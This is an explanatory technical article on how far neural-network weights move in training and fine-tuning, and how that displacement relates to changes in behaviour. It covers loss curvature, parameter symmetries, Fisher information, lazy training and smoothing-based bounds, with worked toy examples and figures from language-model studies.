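# Sharp and Flat Directions in Neural Network Weights, and What Parameter Displacement Says About Behaviour

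## Weights, behaviour and two ways of measuring change

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, with simple nonlinear functions in between. Its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers it multiplies by and adds. A large language model has billions of weights, and training sets their values. Once training stops, the weights determine how the model responds to any text, apart from randomness in how it picks words.

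Moving a trained network's weights a long way in most directions, for instance by adding modest random noise to all of them at once, has little effect on how the network works. Yet some very small edits, a few of them to a single weight, make a language model produce gibberish. Researchers call a direction of change flat if the network's error hardly rises along it, and sharp if the error rises quickly. If we know only how far a model's weights have moved, what can we infer about how its behaviour has changed?

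### Training as movement

Training starts from a loss, which measures how badly the network does on an example. Language models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss of the whole network is the average over examples. Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, write it as L(θ) = (1/m) Σ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ), where θ is all the weights, m is the number of examples, and ℓ is the loss on the input xᵢ with the correct answer yᵢ.

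A gradient step computes whether the loss would rise or fall if each weight grew slightly, then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats this many times. Fine-tuning continues the process from an already trained model, using a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as medical questions or demonstrations of following instructions.

A network's weight vector is the list of all its weights. It is a point in a space with one dimension per weight, just as a pair of numbers is a point on a sheet of paper. For a model with seven billion weights, the space has seven billion dimensions, but lengths and angles follow the same formulas as on paper. The loss gives every point a height, and a gradient step moves the weights a short distance downhill.

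The displacement between two models of the same design is the difference between their weight vectors. Its size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each weight. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) gives figures for a multilingual model that makes decisions in a single pass. The released weight vector had a length of 1427.2, and one round of fine-tuning moved it by 6.34, or about 0.44% of that length. Fine-tuning changed the stored values of all but 6 or 7% of the weights in the three layers reported, but left 81% unchanged in the embeddings, the table that turns tokens into numbers.

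The length of a weight change, such as 6.34, is hard to interpret without knowing how large the original weights were, so people often divide it by the length of the original weights. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) does this separately for each layer. The ratio can still mislead, because some networks can be rescaled in a way that changes their weights without changing the function they compute.

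### Measuring a change in behaviour

The other measure compares outputs rather than weights. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) calls two networks functionally similar when they give similar outputs for the same inputs. It distinguishes this from similarity in internal activity, which can differ even between networks that give the same outputs.

Functional distance is how much two networks' outputs differ on a stated set of inputs. The set has to be stated because nobody can run every possible text, so *LLM DNA* (2025) defines its distance between language models over a random sample. Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, found that a few hundred images were enough to estimate the distance between two image classifiers to within a few percent. That margin covers only sampling error,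 and how the classifiers differ on X-rays can't be estimated from a few hundred photographs of animals.

There are several ways to score the difference between two language models' predictions at one position in a text. Let p be the original model's next-token probabilities and q the altered model's.

- The flip rate is the share of positions at which the two models rank different tokens first.
- Total variation is half the sum of |p − q| over all tokens.
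- KL divergence is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all tokens.

Different measures of behavioural change can give conflicting results. Suppose the original model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, and the altered model gives them 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10. Total variation is 0.10, KL is about 0.022, and the top choice changes. Now suppose 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 become 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. Total variation is again 0.10 and KL is larger, about 0.051, but the top choice does not change.

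Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured all three on 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 open models. The flip rate stayed close to total variation, at a median ratio of 1.05. It grew roughly with the square root of KL. If a small disturbance shifts the model's raw scores by an amount ε, the gap between the two leading tokens changes in proportion to ε, whereas KL grows as ε². A KL four times as large therefore means about twice as many flips, as long as the disturbance is small and the text is the same. The conversion factor from KL to flip rate varied fourfold across models and texts, so a KL figure is hard to interpret without knowing which texts were used.

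In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) measured KL divergence between models on a fixed set of 10,000 texts, in bits per byte. Fine-tuned models had a median divergence of 0.40 from the models they came from. The divergence was 0.95 between random pairs of models from the same family and 2.2 between random pairs across all families.

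### Loss, score and behaviour

Two models with the same loss or benchmark score can behave differently, even though both measures are computed from the models' outputs. For example, on a test of two examples, one model could have losses of 0.1 and 0.5 while another has 0.5 and 0.1. Both average 0.3, but the models do well on different examples.

Real models with equal loss can differ in ability. *Nexus* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changed the training procedure of language models with up to 3 billion weights. Pretraining loss was nearly the same as with the standard method, but at the largest size, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, improved by 15%. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) had already reported small models that kept improving on other tasks after their pretraining loss had levelled off. Lower loss still went with higher judged quality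 among comparable fine-tuning runs in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), but the rank correlation ranged from a strong −0.88 to a weak −0.38.

Two models can also get equal scores while answering differently. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 published comparisons in which a compressed model and its original took the same test. The two scores were exactly equal in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right. Half of the 145 pairs differed on more than 7% of the questions. In the most extreme pair, which took a 198-question test, 34 answers went from correct to wrong after compression and 34 from wrong to correct. Singh warns that exact ties are more likely to occur by chance on short tests. On the other hand, the count leaves out every question on which the compressed model replaced one wrong answer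 with another.

A fixed model's score can also change without any change in its behaviour. Singh changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from a model's text, and its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 0.232 to 0.566 on exactly the same output.

*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that the rate at which two models disagree is at most the sum of their error rates. Two classifiers that are each wrong 10% of the time may disagree on anything from none of the cases to 20% of them, and accuracy alone does not determine where in that range they fall. Models with higher error rates can disagree more. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) compared leading language models that all scored above 60% on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, and found that pairs gave different answers to between 16% and 38% of the questions.

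*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) distinguishes capability metrics, which score one model against the right answers, from distance metrics, which compare one model with another. Accuracy and perplexity (a rescaled loss, explained below) are capability metrics, while flips and KL are distance metrics. Measuring a change in behaviour calls for a distance metric, but even that covers only the inputs somebody chose, and a model's full behaviour is what it does on all possible inputs.

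### Curvature, with two weights

The link between moving the weights and raising the loss is easiest to see in a network with only two weights, a and b, and the loss

L = ½(100a² + 0.01b²).

The loss is lowest at a = 0, b = 0. Moving a distance of 1 from that point along b raises the loss by ½ × 0.01 × 1² = 0.005. Moving only 0.1 along a raises it by ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5, which is a hundred times as much. The loss surface is a long, narrow valley, with its floor along b and steep walls in the a direction.

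Curvature is how fast the slope changes as one moves in a given direction. For the toy loss, it is 100 along a and 0.01 along b. With more weights, there is still a curvature for every direction, and a table called the Hessian, H, determines all of them. Its entry in row i and column j is the second derivative of the loss with respect to weights i and j. According to lecture slides from the University of Toronto, the curvature along a direction v of length 1 is vᵀHv. The toy loss's Hessian has 100 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

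Every Hessian has eigenvectors, which are directions at right angles to one another, and eigenvalues, which are the curvatures along those directions. Together they describe the whole surface near the point. In the toy case, the eigenvectors line up with the two weights. In a real network, a sharp direction is usually a blend of many weights, each changing by its own small amount. The largest eigenvalue is the most common single measure of sharpness at a point. Nobody writes out the full Hessian for a large model, since seven billion weights would need about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries.

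Near a minimum, a displacement of length d in direction u raises the loss by about ½ × d² × (curvature along u). Chen and colleagues use this formula to split the rise in loss into a distance and a directional sharpness. The formula also shows that distance alone is a poor guide to the rise in loss. If the toy network moves 0.1 from its minimum in an unknown direction, the loss could rise by anything from 0.00005 to 0.5. The largest possible rise is 10,000 times the smallest, which is the ratio of the two eigenvalues.

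The formula assumes that the gradient of the loss is zero, but training often stops where it isn't, which adds a term proportional to d. The formula also describes changes in the loss, not in the outputs. *Taylor Approximations* (2021), a chapter of University of Toronto course notes, treats these two kinds of change as separate problems with separate matrices. A displacement can make some answers better and others worse while leaving the average loss unchanged, so a direction that is flat for the loss on one set of texts may still change what the model writes.

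### Inside a language model

Nearly all the language models discussed here are transformers. A transformer keeps a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token of the text. Each layer reads this list and adds something to it, using two parts called attention and the feed-forward block. Attention lets each token's list take in information from the lists of other tokens. The feed-forward block then works on each token separately. It expands the list, applies a nonlinear function, and brings the result back to the original length with a table of weights called the down projection. The output of the down projection is added to the residual stream, where all later layers read it.

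LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta, has 32 such layers. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) lists the model's dimensions as 4,096 numbers per token in the residual stream and 11,008 inside the feed-forward block. Each down projection therefore holds about 45 million weights. Researchers have found super weights in down projections. These are single weights whose removal ruins the text a model generates.

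Researchers usually report a language model's loss as perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

Quantisation stores weights with fewer bits. With 4 bits a weight can take only 16 values, so the software rounds each original weight to a nearby point on a coarse grid. This displaces almost every weight, but none very far. A bit flip, the change of one stored binary digit, displaces only a single weight, sometimes by an enormous amount.

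LoRA is a fine-tuning method that reduces the number of trained weights. It freezes an original weight matrix and adds the product of two thin matrices, which are the only parts trained. This product is the displacement. For one down projection of LLaMA-2-7B, using a rank of 8 means training 120,832 numbers instead of 45 million.

### Why people measure displacement

Anyone with two sets of weights can compute the displacement between them in one pass, with no test questions and without running either model. Displacement answers some questions well, such as which model another was derived from. The model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted 2.9 million repositories in July 2026, and according to *modelDNA* (2026) the field that names a model's parent is optional and unverified. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) found that the distance between two models' weights tracks how many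 steps apart they are in the family tree, and used this to reconstruct family trees. People have also used weight comparisons in public disputes. In September 2024 volunteers compared the weights of Reflection-70B, a model marketed as a breakthrough fine-tune, and the results contradicted the marketing claims.

People compare weights to trace a model's ancestry and also to judge how much fine-tuning has changed its behaviour, but the second inference is less reliable. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) compared fine-tuned models with their originals by their patterns of active neurons and by the cosine similarity of their weights, which equals 1 when two vectors point the same way. It concluded that fine-tuning makes only marginal changes, in a few small subspaces. But the cosine is close to 1 whenever the displacement is small relative to the original weight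 vector. *Altair-Nidhogg* reports a displacement of length 6.34 from a vector of length 1427.2. A displacement of that size cannot bring the cosine below 0.99999 in any direction, so the cosine could not distinguish a harmless fine-tune from a ruinous one.

*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) states that the distance between two networks' weights need not be related to how similarly they behave. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) gives an extreme example. Its 50 models, all trained on the same number theory problem, were separated by high-loss barriers in weight space, yet pairs of them agreed on 99.2% of test predictions on average.

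Distance along a single training run is not a much more dependable measure of behavioural change. Benjamin and colleagues recorded changes in both weights and outputs while an image classifier trained. The same movement of the weights changed the outputs more early in training than later. For most of the run, the passes through the data that moved the weights further tended to change the outputs less. Kishino and colleagues similarly found that late in the training of Pythia, a family of open language models, the weights kept moving after the behaviour had largely settled. Measured from a fixed late checkpoint, the squared displacement grew roughly in proportion to the number of further steps, while KL grew roughly as that number to the power 0.2. Ten times as many steps therefore gave about ten times the squared displacement but only about 1.6 times the KL.

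Displacement can still be evidence about behaviour. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) blended the weights of three closely related models, Llama-2-7B, its chat version and Vicuna, in 36 different proportions. The blends formed an even grid in weight space, and they still formed a continuous grid when mapped by the probabilities they gave to texts. Along the lines between these related models, small changes in the weights changed behaviour only slightly.

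## What theory says about moving weights and changing the function

In blends of three related Llama models, small moves in weight space produced small changes in behaviour, but no general theorem guarantees this. Two networks can compute exactly the same function even if their weights are far apart, and in some directions a displacement can ruin a network even if it is much shorter than a harmless random one. A network with two weights illustrates most of the mathematics behind both facts.

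### Same function, distant weights

Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes, because the next layer only adds up the units' contributions. A layer with m hidden units has m! such equivalent orderings. If the units' weights are roughly unrelated to one another, shuffling all the units displaces their weights by about √2 times their length, or 141%, while the fine-tuning round in *Altair-Nidhogg* moved its model by 0.44%.

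*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) calls a change of this kind a functional parameter symmetry, and requires that it leave the output unchanged on every possible input, so the functional distance between the two networks is zero on any test set. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) give another example in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*. Adding the same constant to all of a model's raw scores does not change its probabilities, so some shifts of the last layer's weights have no effect on the probabilities.

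Another symmetry comes from the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a common nonlinear function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying its input by any positive number α multiplies its output by α, so multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α leaves the network's function unchanged. Each hidden unit has its own α, which can vary continuously, so rescaling gives continuous curves of equivalent networks, whereas reordering gives only separate points. LLaMA models do not use ReLU, but their feed-forward blocks multiply a nonlinear signal by a linear one, and the same rescaling works between the weights that produce the linear signal and the down projection.

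Take a network with one hidden unit and two weights, f(x) = w₂ · relu(w₁ · x), and train it on one example, x = 1 with the correct answer 1. For positive weights the loss is

L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)².

Every pair of weights with w₁w₂ = 1 fits the example perfectly, and all these pairs compute the same function. Two of them are (1, 1) and (1000, 0.001), which are about 999 apart.

On this curve, the Hessian has w₂² and w₁² on its diagonal and 1 in both off-diagonal entries. Its eigenvalues are 0, for the direction along the curve, and w₁² + w₂². The sharpness therefore varies among equivalent networks.

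| Weights | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | f(1) after adding 0.001 to w₂ | Loss after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1.001 | 0.0000005 |
| (10, 0.1) | about 100 | 1.01 | 0.00005 |
| (1000, 0.001) | about 1,000,000 | 2 | 0.5 |

A displacement of 999 left the function unchanged, while one of 0.001 doubled its output. Dividing by the length of the whole weight vector makes this look even stranger, since 0.001 is a millionth of the length of (1000, 0.001). Comparing the change with the size of the individual weight works better here, because w₂ also doubled.

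Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, turned this observation into a general argument against the popular hypothesis that networks at flat minima do better on new data. Suppose a ReLU network's weight matrices θ₁ and θ₂ are rescaled to αθ₁ and θ₂/α. The Hessian H becomes DHD, where D is a diagonal matrix with entries 1/α for θ₁ and α for θ₂. If H is not zero at a minimum, it has at least one positive diagonal entry γ. Suppose γ belongs to θ₁. Rescaling changes it to γ/α², which can be made arbitrarily large by choosing a small enough α. The largest eigenvalue is at least as large as any diagonal entry, so any minimum with a nonzero Hessian can be made arbitrarily sharp without changing the network's behaviour. In deeper networks, the same method can raise many eigenvalues at once.

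Their argument also applies to displacement. We can scale the first layer down until its total length is ε, and scale the second layer up so that the network still computes the same function. A displacement of length ε can then set the whole first layer to zero, which makes the network give the same output for every input. Since ε can be as small as we like, the absolute size of a displacement puts no upper limit on the change in behaviour unless we know more about the network.

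Dinh and colleagues also extend their argument beyond ReLU networks. Rewriting a network's weights θ in new coordinates η, where θ = g(η), changes none of its outputs. At a minimum of the loss, the Hessian in the new coordinates is JᵀHJ, where H is the original Hessian and J is the derivative of g. A suitable g can therefore make a sharp minimum flat or a flat one sharp. They conclude that the geometry of the loss surface has no meaningful link to a function's behaviour without a specified parametrisation.

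### How much of the argument survives

Rescaling does not make sharpness completely arbitrary. In the toy network, w₁² + w₂² cannot fall below 2 as long as w₁w₂ = 1, so (1, 1) is the flattest of the twins. *Towards Theoretically Understanding Why SGD Generalizes Better Than ADAM in Deep Learning* (2020) argues that in larger networks, rescaling two layers can sharpen a flat minimum but can't flatten every sharp one, because it leaves the ratio between two curvatures in the same layer unchanged. Dinh and colleagues could not extend their result to a version of sharpness defined by the worst displacement within a random subspace.

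Whether training produces the extreme twins depends partly on where it starts. *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) proves that the gradient has no component along a continuous symmetry. The loss is constant along the curve of equivalent networks, so its slope in that direction is zero. In the toy network, this means that training with very small steps keeps w₁² − w₂² fixed. A run that starts at (0.1, 0.1) ends at (1, 1), with sharpness 2. A run that starts at (10, 0.01) ends close to (10, 0.1), with sharpness about 100. Both runs learn the same function, but small weight changes can disrupt it more in the second. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) devotes a section to such conserved quantities. Large steps break the conservation, as do optimisers such as Adam that scale each weight's step separately.

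In *Improving Convergence and Generalization Using Parameter Symmetries*, Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2023) interrupt training to move the network to weights that compute the same function but have a steeper gradient. Training then converges faster, so two networks that behave identically now can respond differently to the same further training. Moving to equivalent weights in a flatter region had a negligible effect on held-out loss, which fits Dinh's argument.

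Researchers have replied to Dinh and colleagues by building measures of sharpness that do not change under rescaling. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) lists several. Adaptive sharpness, for example, measures the change in each weight relative to that weight's size. In the toy network, this scaling multiplies the Hessian entry for weights i and j by wᵢwⱼ. Whenever w₁w₂ = 1, all four entries of the resulting matrix are 1, so its largest eigenvalue is 2 at (1, 1), at (1000, 0.001) and at every other such point.

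*Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) points out that several early scale-invariant measures are unaffected only by the rescaling of whole layers, whereas a ReLU network allows a different factor for every unit. Transformers have further symmetries. In basic attention, a layer compares tokens through the product of two weight matrices, so any invertible change to one can be cancelled by the matching inverse change to the other. *Hide & Seek* (da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025) argues that existing sharpness measures fail for transformers because they ignore these richer symmetries, and redefines sharpness to account for them. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) similarly treats all equivalent weight vectors as a single point and defines flatness on the resulting space.

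A measure that is unaffected by rescaling may still be uninformative, though. *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (2023) tested one such measure, relative flatness, and found no significant correlation with the properties of internal representations it studied.

### The average direction and the worst one

With the weights held in one fixed parametrisation, the effect of a short displacement Δ on the loss follows from the second-order expansion

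L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ,

where g is the gradient, which is zero at a minimum, and H is the Hessian.

Suppose the displacement Δ has length r and points in a random direction in d dimensions. On average, an equal share of its squared length, r²/d, lies along each eigenvector of the Hessian H. The expected rise in loss is therefore ½r² · trace(H)/d, where trace(H) is the sum of the eigenvalues. The gradient term averages to zero because a random direction is as likely to point uphill as downhill. The worst displacement of the same length lies entirely along the sharpest direction and raises the loss by ½r² · λmax, where λmax is the largest eigenvalue.

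The average and worst-case increases in loss hardly differ with two weights, but they can differ by a huge factor with many. For example, if a network has a million weights and its Hessian has ten eigenvalues of 100 and the rest at 0.001, the trace is about 2,000. A random displacement of length 1 then raises the loss by about 0.001 on average, while the worst one raises it by 50. A random displacement would have to be about 224 times longer to raise the loss by 50 on average, if the quadratic formula still held at that length. The next section covers measurements of how closely real networks resemble this example.

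In this example most random directions also give similar results, typically within about a fifth of the average, so a single random direction is a fair sample of the others. But sampling one does not help find the sharp directions. A random direction in a million dimensions typically has an overlap of only 0.001 with any particular eigenvector, so testing thousands of random displacements would reveal almost nothing about the worst case.

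A minimum with eigenvalues 5 and 5 is flatter in its worst direction than one with eigenvalues 6 and 1, because its largest eigenvalue is smaller, but it is sharper on average, because its trace is larger. *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (Wen, Ma and Li, 2022) analyses a method that seeks flat minima by computing each gradient at a slightly displaced set of weights where the loss is higher. The paper proves that, for small displacements and small training steps, the method lowers the largest eigenvalue when each step uses all the training examples, and the trace when each step uses a single example. A network trained for flatness may therefore be flat in only one of these senses, depending on the batch size.

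### Converting displacement into output change

The Hessian describes only changes in the loss. For small displacements, the Fisher information matrix F measures the change in the model's outputs directly. For a given input, let p(y) be the probability the model gives to output y, and let v be the gradient of log p(y) with respect to all the weights. F is the average of vvᵀ over a stated set of inputs, with the outputs for each input drawn from the model's own probabilities, without using the correct answers.

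For a small displacement, the KL divergence between the original and the altered model is

KL ≈ ½ΔᵀFΔ.

KL is zero at Δ = 0 and is never negative, so its slope there is zero and the formula has no term proportional to Δ. The formula therefore holds even if training stopped before reaching a minimum. It also fits Felicio's square-root relation between KL and the flip rate.

Dinh and colleagues describe this kind of matrix as the natural way to define flatness, since people want to control the function rather than the weights. They add that for neural networks the conversion rate differs from point to point in weight space. It is also zero along symmetries, where moving the weights leaves the outputs unchanged. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers*, work out this degeneracy for the symmetries of attention. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of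 SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) defines a measure of sharpness that uses the Fisher matrix instead of ordinary length and stays the same under reparametrisation.

The toy network shows that the formula can be exact for a small move and badly wrong for a long one. Suppose the network's prediction is a bell curve of variance 1 centred on f(x), and x = 1 is the only test input, so that KL is half the squared change in f(1). At (1000, 0.001), the formula predicts that adding 0.001 to w₂ produces a KL of ½ × 1000² × 0.001² = 0.5, which is exactly right. For the long move from (1, 1) to (1000, 0.001), the formula with F measured at (1, 1) predicts a KL of about 498,000, but the true value is zero. The equivalent networks lie on a curve, and the straight-line approximation taken at (1, 1) is far from that curve by the end of the move.

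F can also underestimate the effect of a displacement, because it is computed at the current weights. Suppose a ReLU unit has an incoming weight of −0.1, an outgoing weight of 5, and an input x that is always positive. The unit outputs zero, small changes to either weight have no effect, and the corresponding entries of F are zero. But changing the incoming weight to +0.1, a displacement of only 0.2, makes the unit add 0.5x to the network's output.

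This formula works poorly for large changes to a single weight, such as deleting a huge weight or flipping a stored bit that makes an ordinary weight enormous. Such a change can switch units on or off, or push the output probabilities close to 0 or 1, and a quadratic fitted around the old weights doesn't capture either effect. The later sections on single weights and bit flips therefore rely more on experiments than on this formula.

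### Wide networks can learn while hardly moving

Training can also change the output a lot while moving the weights only a little. Suppose a network has m weights, each about 1 in size, and a unit change in any one of them changes the output by 1/√m. Moving every weight by 1/√m in the direction that increases the output raises it by 1, since m × (1/√m) × (1/√m) = 1. This displacement has length 1, while the weight vector has length about √m, so the relative displacement is about 10% with 100 weights and 0.1% with a million.

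The small changes add up because they all push the output the same way. In a random displacement of length 1, the contributions mostly cancel, so the output typically changes by only 1/√m. With a million weights, the displacement that fits the data changes the output a thousand times as much as random noise of equal length.

As a network's layers grow wider, the relative displacement of its weights during training can shrink towards zero, even though the network goes from random outputs to fitting its training data. Researchers call this lazy training. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019) shows that the network's first-order expansion around its initial weights approximates it more closely throughout training as the layers grow wider.

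Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) argue in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that lazy training comes from how a model's output is scaled, not from width itself. They multiply the output of a model that initially outputs zero by a factor α. As α grows, the distance the weights move in a fixed training time shrinks in proportion to 1/α, and the model behaves more like its linear approximation. Wide networks become lazy when their usual scaling introduces such a factor. A network that sums m hidden units and multiplies the sum by 1/√m becomes lazy as m grows. If it multiplies by 1/m instead, which is the critical case in their analysis, the units keep moving substantially at any width.

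Lazy training can fit the training data and still do poorly on new data. Chizat and colleagues trained two-layer networks to imitate a small network with three hidden neurons. With small initial weights, the trained network found the directions of those three neurons. With large initial weights, it also reached almost zero training loss, with only a small displacement, but it did not find the neurons and did worse on new data. Standard image classifiers also got worse as the researchers made their training lazier, until they were no better than some classical linear methods. Chizat and colleagues think lazy training is unlikely to explain the successes of neural networks on difficult tasks.

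Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, use lazy training to explain why fine-tuning might preserve a large model's abilities. As the network's width goes to infinity, under a particular scaling of the weights, the displacement needed to learn a new task goes to zero. They offer this as an intuition, and it is hard to know how well the limit describes a real language model. Even if it does, the model has learned the new task through that tiny displacement, so the displacement's size can't be evidence that behaviour stayed the same.

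### A guarantee that covers every direction

Since random noise says so little about the worst direction, one might give up on guarantees altogether. Chen and colleagues recover one by changing what the guarantee is about. They consider a benchmark score between 0 and 1 and average it over many copies of the model, each with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every weight. Call this average p. If fine-tuning then moves the weights by a distance r, in any direction at all, the noise-averaged score afterwards is at least

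Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The result comes from randomised smoothing, a technique that other researchers developed to protect classifiers from maliciously altered inputs.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the original weights, and fine-tuning shifts that cloud by r. If r is much smaller than σ, the old and new clouds overlap almost completely, so their average scores can't differ much. This holds even if small changes in the weights can change the score abruptly.

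Chen and colleagues apply the bound to Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7.6 billion weights. With σ = 0.003, they find a noise-averaged score of at least 0.9 on a test of whether the model responds safely to harmful requests. The guaranteed score is 0.83 at a displacement of 0.001. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, it falls to 0.5 at r = 1.28 × 0.003, or about 0.004, and it is 0.02 at a displacement of 0.01. A typical noise vector is much longer than these displacements, with length √(7.6 billion) × 0.003, or about 260.

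The model tolerates random displacements of length 260, but the theorem's guarantee covers only displacements up to about 0.004, some 68,000 times shorter. The noise vector is long because it has billions of small components. Its typical size along any single direction, including the direction of fine-tuning, is just 0.003, and only the component along the fine-tuning direction helps the overlap. For fixed σ and p, the ratio between the two lengths grows with the square root of the number of weights. A higher starting score helps little, since even p = 0.99 moves the 0.5 point out only to 0.007.

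All the fine-tuned models that Chen and colleagues measured lay outside the guaranteed region. The shortest displacement was 0.071, after a brief run on harmful examples at a low learning rate. A model outside the region may still have its abilities, because the theorem allows for the most damaging possible arrangement of good and bad weights, and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't usually follow the worst direction.

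Another limitation is that the bound covers the noise-averaged model, both before and after fine-tuning, while people normally run a model with one fixed set of weights. The fine-tuned weights could lie in a small region where the model behaves badly, even if most of the noisy copies around them behave well. The guarantee as stated would apply only if one kept adding noise to the weights when using the model.

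### Same function, different tolerance of noise

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show that two models can have learned the same function even if random noise ruins one and leaves the other intact. They analysed deep linear networks, which multiply an input by one weight matrix after another with no nonlinear function in between. With two layers, the output is W₂W₁x. Replacing W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, leaves the output unchanged. This allows far more ways to change the weights without changing the function than ReLU rescaling does.

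For these networks, Braun and colleagues derived the exact expected loss when independent noise is added to the weights. If the noise in each layer is suitably scaled, the extra loss depends on the total squared size of the hidden activity plus the total squared size of W₂. Noise in W₂ does more harm when the hidden activity it multiplies is large, and noise in W₁ does more harm when large output weights amplify it. Twins can differ in both quantities, so they can differ in how well they tolerate noise. The most tolerant twins are those with the smallest sum.

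The same result holds for the two-weight network. Adding independent noise of standard deviation 0.001 to each weight raises the expected loss by about 0.000001 at (1, 1) and by about 0.5 at (1000, 0.001).

In a linear network, the expected increase in loss from input noise depends only on the product W₂W₁, which is the function the network computes. Two networks that give the same output on every input are therefore equally robust to input noise. The effect of weight noise also depends on how the function is split between W₁ and W₂.

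Braun and colleagues checked whether this carries over to nonlinear networks. They trained two-layer ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, starting from eight different sets of small random weights. They then altered each network in ways that kept its outputs the same:

- rescaling its units
- adding units with outgoing weights of zero
- duplicating units and halving their outgoing weights
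- changing input weights that the training images never used.

When noise was added to the weights, the rescaled networks and both kinds of enlarged network lost accuracy faster than the originals. Networks with duplicated units lost less accuracy than the other altered networks because the noise in the copies partly averaged out. Changing the unused input weights didn't affect sensitivity to weight noise, but it made the networks more sensitive to image noise, because that noise altered pixels that had been constant in training. With almost no noise of either kind, all the versions were equally accurate.

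The originals may owe some of their robustness to their small starting weights. In the toy network, a start close to zero led to the flattest twin, and a lopsided start led to a sharper one. A noise test on a trained model therefore partly reflects how the model was initialised and trained. Two models that give the same output for every input can still score differently on the test.

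## Measurements of curvature at trained networks

The invented network of a million weights had ten sharp directions and almost no curvature in the others. Real networks have a similar pattern, which researchers have measured in language models with billions of weights. In language models, however, curvature decreases gradually from the sharp directions to the flat ones, with no clear gap between them. A model's sharpness also depends a good deal on its learning rate, the number that multiplies the gradient to give each training step.

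### Sharpness in a model with seven billion weights

*A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to measure curvature in large models without using the Hessian. The method tries longer and longer steps in the direction of the next training update until the loss is higher than it was at the start. Critical sharpness is defined as 2 divided by the learning rate at which this happens. Finding it usually takes five or six forward passes.

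In a valley with curvature c, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the valley floor by 1 − ηc. The loss rises when this factor is below −1, which happens once η exceeds 2/c. Critical sharpness is 2 divided by this threshold learning rate, so here it equals c. With many directions and plain gradient steps, critical sharpness is roughly an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, each weighted by the share of the squared gradient that lies along its eigenvector. It can be well below the largest eigenvalue if the gradient lies mostly along other eigenvectors.

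Kalra and colleagues measured critical sharpness on saved copies of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model. It dropped quickly at the start of training, then rose through the rest of pretraining, which covered 4 trillion tokens, and through a further 50 billion tokens of curated text. Smaller networks had already shown this pattern, so it occurs in both small and large models. But the learning rate was falling for nearly all of OLMo-2's training, and a falling learning rate lets sharpness rise, for reasons given below. The OLMo-2 result therefore reflects the training schedule as well as the model's size.

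### Eigenvalues of a matrix nobody can write down

To learn about directions other than the one training is taking, researchers need the Hessian's eigenvalues. They can get these without building the matrix, as long as they can multiply it by any chosen vector v. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along v:

Hv ≈ (∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)) / 2ε.

This takes two gradient computations, which any developer who can train the model can do. In the earlier two-weight valley, with curvatures of 100 along a and 0.01 along b, a vector of length 1 along a gives a product of length 100.

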